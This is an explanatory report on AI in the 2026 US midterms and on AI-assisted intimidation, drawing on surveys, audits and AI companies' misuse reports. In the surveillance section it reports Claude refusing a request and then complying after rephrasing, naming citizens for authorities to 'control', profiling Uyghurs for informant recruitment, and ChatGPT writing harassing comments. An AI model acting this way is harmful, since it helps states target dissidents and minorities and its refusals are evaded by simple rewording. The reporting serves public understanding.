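Political campaigns used far more AI in 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-made ads worth more than $137 million by October, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026). The project thought its total was "almost certainly" too low, because AI is hard to detect even in ads meant to reach as many people as possible.

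James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for senator in Texas, was one of the main targets. PolitiFact reported that the pro-Trump group Citizens for Sanity posted six AI ads about him within several days. One of the group's ads showed him wearing a dress and singing a version of "Favorite Things", according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). Talarico won in November. According to Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), such ads failed to sway voters, and Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use AI.

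Attack ads often try to make people fear a candidate, which differs from making them afraid to vote. One 2026 ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Muslim Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Muslim viewers could reasonably have found it menacing. But its makers apparently wanted to turn voters against El-Sayed, and they showed it to the general public.

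In October the FBI warned that scammers were cloning candidates' voices to get money and voters' personal data (Markovic, 2026, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*). The scammers also set up fake voter-registration pages and fake political action committees, which are groups that raise money for campaigns. People who fill in a fake registration page may later find they can't vote, although the scammers only wanted their details. Stolen names, addresses and phone numbers could also help an intimidation campaign find targets, but there is no sign that anyone has used them that way.

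Campaigns also used chatbots to talk to voters. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that chatbots could give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. A chatbot that misstated the eligibility rules could accidentally scare off a voter the campaign was trying to win over, telling them much the same thing as a deliberately false warning.

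General-purpose chatbots pose a similar risk because they sometimes give voters wrong information. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that Kevin Greene of Princeton University found chatbots were about 92% to 95% accurate on most questions about when, where and how to vote and who is eligible. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese, so Spanish speakers, whom intimidation campaigns have repeatedly targeted with false warnings, were also the most likely of the three groups to get a wrong answer. Only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, which limits the harm.

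Many people posted AI-made falsehoods with no threat in them. *This image of blue-haired 'California voter' is AI-generated* (Tuquero, 2026) debunked a typical example in June, a fake picture of a voter stuffing a ballot box. But such pictures can lead to threats. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of false claims about elections, and that AI helps support some of those claims. If someone believes a fake picture and makes a threatening call to an official, AI has played a part in the intimidation, but the case fails the test because AI did not write the threat. No count seems to cover cases like this.

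### The video of masked police at the polls

One AI video from 2026 showed the kind of scene an intimidation campaign might use. On September 14, a TikTok user uploaded a clip of masked men marked "Police" walking around a polling station and looking at how people were voting. The user labelled it as AI-generated. Two days later, someone posted it on X as "Trump's version of Midterm Election 2026". Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Masked Police Officers Walking Around Polling Station* (2026) traced the clip to TikTok, found no news reports of such an incident, and reported that a detection program rated the clip as certain to be AI-made.

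The person who posted it on X was evidently criticising Trump. Nothing suggests that either user wanted to stop anyone from voting or sent the clip to a particular group, so it meets only the condition about AI. But the clip could still have frightened people, and someone who wanted to keep immigrants' families from voting could have posted the same one. Classifying such a case depends on knowing what an anonymous account-holder intended.

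Many voters were already worried about immigration officers at the polls. In a September poll by the University of California San Diego, 40% of respondents thought officers were likely to appear at polling places in their area, and the figure was higher among minorities, according to Newsroom America's *PolitiFact Reports Fear Over ICE at Polls* (2026), a summary of reporting by PolitiFact's Ellen Hine. ICE is the American immigration enforcement agency. The administration said it had no plans to send agents to the polls in large numbers but did not rule out sending some in particular situations. Trump had not dismissed the idea when a reporter asked him about it in May. Because the president's own words were in the news, the video probably added little to people's fear.

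Federal agents did turn up at some polling places during early voting, and voters who saw them would not have known why. Terpstra (2026), in *Federal agents are ending up at polling places*, reviewed the incidents and found that the agents had come for unrelated reasons, with no deliberate attempt to interfere.

The rumour was already circulating in February 2020, when a Facebook user wrote that "I.C.E. will be at every polling station" that November and asked people to spread the message (PolitiFact, 2020). ICE denied it. Such a message is easy to write without AI. In 2026, AI added pictures to the rumour, but it is unknown whether they kept more people away from the polls than the text did.

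### Threats in 2026 that did not need AI

In October 2026 somebody sent more than 100 suspicious letters to election officials, and officials in Louisiana and Oklahoma found white powder in theirs, according to Votebeat's *More than 100 suspicious letters sent to election officials* (2026). Letters also went to at least one senator and a pollster. On election day federal authorities charged an Oklahoma City man with mailing hundreds of letters containing white powder and warnings about treason before the 2024 and 2026 elections, according to PBS News' *Man charged with mailing hundreds of letters containing powder to officials* (2026). If the charge is right, one person frightened public officials by mail across two election cycles. A language model could have varied his wording, but the threat came from the powder.

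The same day, a caller made a bomb threat against a polling place at a high school in Gibraltar, Michigan, and voters had to cast their ballots outside (Scripps News, *Voting moved outside following bomb threat at Michigan polling location*, 2026). A bomb threat in Ohio also briefly moved voting outdoors. An election security center reported limited threats overall that day (DiMolfetta, *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*, 2026). Nothing in the reports suggests that the Michigan caller used a synthetic voice, though it is possible.

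As of early December, no state official, hotline or research group appears to have described a campaign of AI-generated threats against voters in the midterms. The table sorts the main American cases.

| Case | Did AI make it? | Meant to frighten? | Aimed at a group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Biden call, January 2024 | Yes | Disputed | Yes, likely Democrats |
| Texts to young people in Wisconsin, October 2024 | No evidence | Probably | Yes |
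| Bomb hoaxes at polling places, November 2024 | No evidence | Yes | Probably |
| Racist mass texts, November 2024 | No evidence | Yes | Yes |
| White powder letters, 2024 and 2026 | No evidence | Yes | Yes, mainly public officials |
| AI attack ads, 2026 | Yes | Not about voting | No |
| Scams with cloned candidates' voices, 2026 | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Video of masked police, September 2026 | Yes | Apparently not | No |
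| Bomb threats in Michigan and Ohio, November 2026 | No evidence | Yes | Unknown |

One month after the midterms is early to conclude that no AI-enabled intimidation campaigns took place. McLaughlin's account of the November 2024 texts came out three months after they were sent, and Kim and colleagues published their study of the 2016 ads ten years later. Bode and Groome published their article two weeks after the midterms, but it reports on a meeting held a few days before the vote, so the speakers could not have discussed what happened on election day.

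### Were the fears overblown?

Skeptics of the AI threat can point to a poor record of prediction. According to The American Prospect (2026), officials and technology companies prepared for an "AI apocalypse" in 2024 that never arrived. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) repeated the warning before the 2026 vote. Many AI ads then appeared, but one of the most deepfaked candidates won anyway. The people who sent threats evidently found mail, phones and free email accounts sufficient.

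A common explanation for why little happened in 2024 is that precautions worked. Daniel Schiff told Tuquero that new state laws, bans, public warnings and the companies' safeguards had all mattered. Meta and OpenAI said their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of leading candidates. If this explanation is right, the fears were reasonable.

But those precautions mostly concerned pictures and voices. The Washington Post found in 2023 that ChatGPT would still write campaign messages for specific kinds of voter, despite OpenAI's rules, and open-weight models were already available. Anyone who wanted to generate a thousand tailored threats in 2024 probably could have. Safeguards therefore don't adequately explain the lack of known AI-written threats. Either few people wanted to send them, or nobody recognised that the threats they saw were AI-written.

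The second possibility is the main reply to the sceptics. A cloned voice of a president invites an investigation, because people know that the president didn't make the call, and forensic companies can analyse the recording. A written threat carries no such clue. Suppose n campaigns took place, and that for each one there is a chance d that the public learns both that it happened and that AI made it. The chance of hearing about none of them is

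(1 − d)^n

If half of all campaigns come to light, and investigators can then show that AI was involved in 80% of voice cases but only 10% of text cases, d is 0.4 for voice and 0.05 for text. With ten AI campaigns of each kind, the chance of hearing about none would be 0.6% for voice and 60% for text. These inputs are guesses, but they show why a lack of reports is strong evidence against a wave of cloned-voice threats and very weak evidence against a wave of AI-written ones.

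But a campaign can come to light even if no one proves that it used AI. If half of all campaigns come to light, as assumed above, ten text campaigns would have left about five unexplained waves of threats in the news. At least two sets of threatening texts from 2024 could fit, one in Wisconsin and one after the election, and the wording of both suggests that many people got the same short script. No mass threatening texts on the scale of November 2024 seem to have made the news around the 2026 midterms, so a large AI-written campaign against American voters that year is unlikely.

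Small campaigns are harder to detect. If only one in twenty were discovered, because each went to a few hundred people and every message was different, there would be about a 60% chance that ten such campaigns all went unnoticed. Similarly, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who became a critic of the company, told Xinhua that someone who keeps changing an online post slightly will get some versions past the moderators.

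The calm of past elections is also weaker evidence about future ones because campaigns' use of AI changed between 2024 and 2026. The American Prospect notes that in 2024 campaigns feared a public backlash if they used AI, and that fakes had visible flaws such as extra fingers. Two years later, campaigns were spending over a hundred million dollars on AI ads. But anonymous senders of threats have had cheap models for as long as campaigns have, and backlash was never much of a deterrent for them, so the growth in advertising is only modest evidence that they will adopt AI too.

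Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that people worry about the wrong harm, and that the greater danger is people dismissing something real as a deepfake. Politicians did this in 2024. Trump falsely said that AI had produced a picture of a crowd at a Harris rally, and Mark Robinson, then North Carolina's lieutenant governor, blamed AI for offensive comments that CNN had traced to him.

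Persily's concern applies to intimidation. In September 2026, fact-checkers explained that the video of masked police was fake. If armed men had actually entered a polling station in November and a voter had filmed them, officials could have dismissed the recording as another fake, and a court might not have had time to establish that it was genuine before the polls closed.

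## Has AI been used to harass groups outside elections?

Yes, and the evidence is stronger than for threats to voters. State-linked groups have used AI against exiles and religious minorities, people have made sexual deepfakes of many women politicians, and a teenager in California used a computer-generated voice to make hoax calls to schools and places of worship. In some of these cases, an AI company had records of the organisers' requests. Most of the harassment would probably have happened without AI, though.

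### Exiles and diaspora communities

Some governments threaten critics who have moved abroad, a practice researchers call transnational repression. ECNL (2026), a European group that works on the law for charities and campaigners, describes the digital version as states or their proxies using technology to monitor, intimidate or silence people across borders. These efforts closely fit the definition of an intimidation campaign because they aim to silence people. Salaried staff carry them out, so the cost of writing messages matters less than it would for someone like Scott Rhodes.

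OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the most detailed account, based on status reports that an organiser asked ChatGPT to polish. OpenAI banned the organiser's ChatGPT account after linking the user to Chinese law enforcement. The status reports covered "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party. According to one report, 300 people in the user's province worked on these operations, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The reports described thousands of fake accounts, more than 300 foreign platforms and over 100 tactics.

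Some tactics were meant to frighten. Operators posed as American immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. They used more than 50 fake accounts to post hostile comments against one pro-Taiwan account on X, and sent its owner terrorist images by direct message. They also spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was alive. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on the same false rumours in 2023, which supports the user's description of events.

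AI seems to have played a modest role. The user edited the reports with ChatGPT, and the posts OpenAI found online did not appear to come from its models. The user said that teams had tried open-weight Chinese models and described using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The user also suggested that operators had once used AI-made screenshots to support false complaints about dissidents.

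A campaign in Canada used AI more visibly. It began in August 2024 and attacked ten Mandarin-speaking critics of China with 100 to 200 posts a day, more than 5,000 in all. RRM Canada, the government unit that monitors foreign manipulation of information, describes the campaign in *Canada targeted in a new Chinese transnational repression campaign linked to ‘Spamouflage’*. Spamouflage is a network of fake accounts that researchers have followed since 2019 and that Meta has tied to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

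The network made deepfake videos in which one commentator seemed to accuse Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, and other officials of corruption and affairs. It posted them under the accounts of government departments, apparently hoping the police would investigate the commentator. A website published the phone numbers and home addresses of the other nine, and dozens of fake accounts posted sexual deepfakes of one of them. The Bureau's *She Exposed Beijing's Secret Police* identifies the target of these images as Yao Zhang, a Quebec accountant turned influencer, and says the attacks began after she travelled to Taiwan in January 2024.

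RRM Canada concluded that AI had produced some or all of this material because the sound and pictures were obviously distorted. It had high confidence that China was responsible, partly because some of the accounts had been used in earlier Spamouflage campaigns and stray Chinese characters repeatedly appeared in the posts. Global Affairs Canada published the finding in March 2025 in *Rapid Response Mechanism Canada detects second ‘Spamouflage’ campaign targeting Canada-based Chinese-language commentators*.

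Hardly anyone else saw the posts, and nearly all of those on X had at most one like, share or comment. But posts can intimidate their targets without reaching anyone else, and these targets could not easily avoid them. RRM Canada (2023) estimated that a smaller campaign against the same commentator had probably sent him hundreds of thousands of alerts in a month. Some of the later posts said that he deserved to die. AI companies often judge a campaign's impact by counting likes and shares, which are a poor measure of that sort of harm.

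Harassers have also used the post. In late 2025 Carmen Lau and Ted Hui, Hong Kong activists living in exile, revealed that someone had been distributing sexually explicit deepfakes of them and their families in Britain and Australia. Police in both countries failed to trace the images' origins, according to Human Rights Watch's *Sexual Harassment of Chinese Critics Abroad* (2025). The letters about Lau went from China to neighbours in Maidenhead, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. Lau called the pictures "AI-generated or photo-shopped", so it is not certain that AI made them.

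Exiles faced sexual smears and threats made without AI. In interviews and questionnaires for *Security without Safety* (Anstis, 2026), exiled women activists who identify as queer described spyware, phishing, threats of gendered violence and smear campaigns. Anstis argues that the usual digital security advice does little for people whose attackers target their reputation or identity.

### Surveillance of religious and ethnic minorities

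Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of its cases about minorities involve finding and profiling people, which an organiser has to do before threatening them.

In one case, an operator working in Chinese used Anthropic's model, Claude, to try to recruit informants. Claude sorted messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups used by or about Uyghurs in Syria. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in western China. Claude helped identify people with money troubles, and the operator picked out those who still had relatives in Xinjiang, whom Chinese police can use to pressure them. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude wrote messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

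The same operator planned to attack journalists at the *Uyghur Post*, a diaspora news outlet, with false complaints and networks of fake accounts. Anthropic describes the plan but does not report that it was carried out. Claude declined several of the operator's requests, including requests for covert interrogation and large numbers of fake personas.

Another operation in China compiled files on Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Each file had a section on scandals and other points of leverage. The operators also collected floor plans of religious buildings. A single desk did work that had once taken several teams of analysts.

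Iranian groups used Claude in similar ways. One unit analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to watch. A propaganda operation produced hostile material about the Bahá'í, a religious minority that Iran persecutes. Another actor with links to Iran profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora.

Claude refused when a user linked to a Chinese police unit asked for a report on suppressing unrest, but it complied when the user rephrased the request, and named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control". OpenAI reports in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, the dissident known online as Teacher Li, for one group of Chinese accounts, but wrote batches of comments harassing dissidents and repeating antisemitic claims for another. Most of the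 posts OpenAI traced to the two groups drew little or no response.

AI companies' reports are good evidence of what users typed, but not of what happened next. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026), in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, examined Anthropic's cases for Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. They concluded that AI can now do the work of some of the linguists, analysts and engineers that digital repression used to require. According to the summary in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), they also noted that nothing in the cases shows the surveillance leading to physical attacks. They want AI companies to warn the affected communities, because the people under surveillance usually aren't the company's customers and would otherwise never find out.

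### Women in public life

Surveys suggest that AI-assisted abuse of prominent women is common. According to UN Türkiye, nearly one in four of the women activists, human rights defenders and journalists who answered a 2025 survey for UN Women reported AI-assisted online violence, such as deepfakes or manipulated content. Of the journalists, 42% reported offline harm connected with online abuse, more than double the share in 2020. The 42% figure covers all online abuse, so it doesn't show how much AI contributed.

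*Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives further results from the survey, which covered 119 countries. Accounts of the survey's size conflict. Global Issues' *Abuse of women journalists made ‘easier and more damaging’ by AI* (2026) gives 641 participants, 12% of whom had had personal images shared without their consent, while Naharnet's *Rise in online violence against women journalists and activists* gives more than 6,900. The two figures may count different groups. Neither would make the sample representative, because women who have suffered abuse have more reason to answer questions about it. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether AI was involved.

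Audits of deepfake websites avoid that problem by searching for the names of every member of a parliament. The American Sunlight Project, a research group that studies disinformation, did this for the US Congress in 2024. Its report *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress* found 35,239 mentions of 26 members on eleven sites that host sexual deepfakes. Twenty-five of the 26 were women, according to The Markup's *1 in 6 congresswomen targeted by AI-generated sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024). Nearly one in six women in Congress appeared on the sites, compared with one in 386 men. Party made no significant difference to whether a member appeared.

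The European results are similar. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, checked 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and linked 138 of the women (one in 14) and nine of the men (one in 500) to deepfake pornography. After adjusting for age, prominence, political leaning and other factors, women were 33 times as likely as men to be linked to it.

| | US Congress, 2024 | EU national parliaments, 2026 |
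|---|---|---|
| Women found | 25 | 138 |
| Men found | 1 | 9 |
| Share of women | Nearly 1 in 6 | 1 in 14 |
| Share of men | 1 in 386 | 1 in 500 |

These counts of mentions can overstate the number of fake images, because one video can produce many mentions and a page can name a politician without showing a fake. Some of the pages Shultz found only paired a politician's biography and ordinary photographs with a link to an app that makes fake nudes. The counts also miss images that people make on their own computers or share in private chats, which a search of public websites can't find.

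Laws against deepfakes may not help much. In the European audit, countries with such laws showed no lower exposure, and Shultz attributes this to weak enforcement. Shultz's earlier *Who Gets Deepfaked?* reported the opposite, based on a preliminary study of about 2,200 legislators in eight democracies. The later study is larger and deserves more weight, but comparing countries at one point in time can't show what a law changed. Removing images is also hard. More than a month after the authorities seized one large deepfake site, Google still returned 47 of its records. In Washington, the sites took down most of the images soon after the researchers warned the members of Congress, but a private citizen would be unlikely to get such a fast response.

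As far as anyone knows, most of this material isn't part of an intimidation campaign. It targets women far more often than men, but there is no sign of a single organiser, and many of the people who make or watch these fakes may never think about whether the woman shown will see them. It becomes intimidation when someone uses it to silence her, as the accounts that attacked the Canadian critic did. RRM Canada had not previously seen Spamouflage use sexual deepfakes against anyone in Canada. By then, AI image tools could easily produce such pictures from an ordinary photograph, and politicians and journalists can hardly avoid being photographed.

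### Hoax emergency calls to schools and places of worship

Swatting means making a false emergency call so that armed police rush to an address. Alan Filion, a teenager from Lancaster, California, made more than 375 swatting and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024, according to the Justice Department. His targets included schools, universities, religious institutions, officials and private individuals across the United States. In one call, he claimed to be armed and about to carry out a mass shooting at a mosque in Sanford, Florida. He pleaded guilty to making threats, and in February 2025 a federal judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

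Filion sold the calls as a service. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox reported for Vice that a Telegram account called Torswats was charging $75 to close a school and using a computer-generated voice for its calls. The voice disguised the caller's voice without imitating anyone else's. Ordinary text-to-speech software, which is much older than modern voice cloning, can do this.

It is unclear how far Filion chose his targets by race or religion. He admitted threatening the mosque and a historically Black college, so Muslims and Black students had reason to feel singled out. But he also called ordinary high schools and took orders from customers, whose motives are mostly missing from the public record. Overall, this looks more like the work of someone seeking money and attention than a campaign against one community.

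### Would these campaigns have run without AI?

In October 2025, the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. Later that month, the user returned with a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead. OpenAI then found a matching hashtag and cartoons online. The person posting the cartoons had labelled some of them as AI-made, but they did not seem to come from OpenAI's models. The refusal did not stop the organisation, which had plenty of staff and could turn to other models.

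For the other cases the answer has to come from what the organisers could do before. The table gives a judgement on each.

| Campaign | What AI added | Would it have run without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese "cyber special operations" against exiles | Help with reports, translation and monitoring | Almost certainly |
| Spamouflage in Canada | Realistic fake videos and sexual images | Yes, with cruder material |
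| Letters about Hong Kong activists | Realism, if AI made the images | Yes |
| Outreach to Uyghurs in Syria | Fluent Arabic and quick replies | Only with an Arabic speaker |
| Files on religious leaders | Volume | Yes, with more staff |
| Sexual deepfakes of women politicians | Realism and volume | On a much smaller scale |
| Torswats hoax calls | A disguised voice | Probably |

AI mattered most in the cases that involved foreign languages or sexual images. Without AI or an interpreter, a Chinese-speaking operator could not have kept up a conversation in Syrian dialect for days. People could paste a politician's face onto a naked body long before AI, but doing it convincingly took skill and time, and video was harder still.

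The volume of posts seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Spamouflage was flooding platforms years before language models became widely available, and the Canadian posts still repeated the same two or three stories in nearly identical words, which a language model could easily have varied. Either the operators didn't bother, or they had no reason to because the posts had almost no real audience.

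None of these cases is known to involve an AI system writing individual threats to thousands of people. The closest is the outreach in Syria, which involved a small number of targets and offers of money. The documented tools could probably support tailored intimidation of a whole community, but nobody has been publicly caught doing it.

### The forecast of AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*, Schroeder, Kunst and colleagues (2026) forecast a more serious version of these campaigns. They describe a swarm as a large set of AI-run accounts that keep consistent identities, remember past exchanges, coordinate with each other and adapt to people's responses with little human supervision. Among other harms, they expect swarms to harass critics at scale while looking like a crowd of angry members of the public. Their forecast concerns what the technology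 could do and isn't based on an observed attack of this kind.

Parts of a swarm have since appeared in separate operations. Anthropic found that a group aligned with the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition movement, had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy the activist's style and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. A company in Istanbul used Claude to build a platform that ran about a thousand fake X accounts for political clients in Malaysia and tried to make each account look established before using it. Another firm had prepared more than 255 synthetic accounts while building a tool to profile people in Iran and the Gulf, but Anthropic found no evidence that it had used them against real targets.

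Nobody has yet documented all of this working together to harass a group of critics. People still chose the targets and messages in these operations, and the fake accounts mostly failed to attract a real audience, but an organiser who only wants to frighten a few dozen exiles doesn't need one. The Canadian commentator received a flood of crude, repetitive alerts, which a person or a filter can learn to recognise as spam, but replies that responded to what he had just written would be harder to ignore.

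A swarm would still need to post on platforms, which can remove its accounts. By the Chinese user's count, platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts attacking Takaichi within the first few days.
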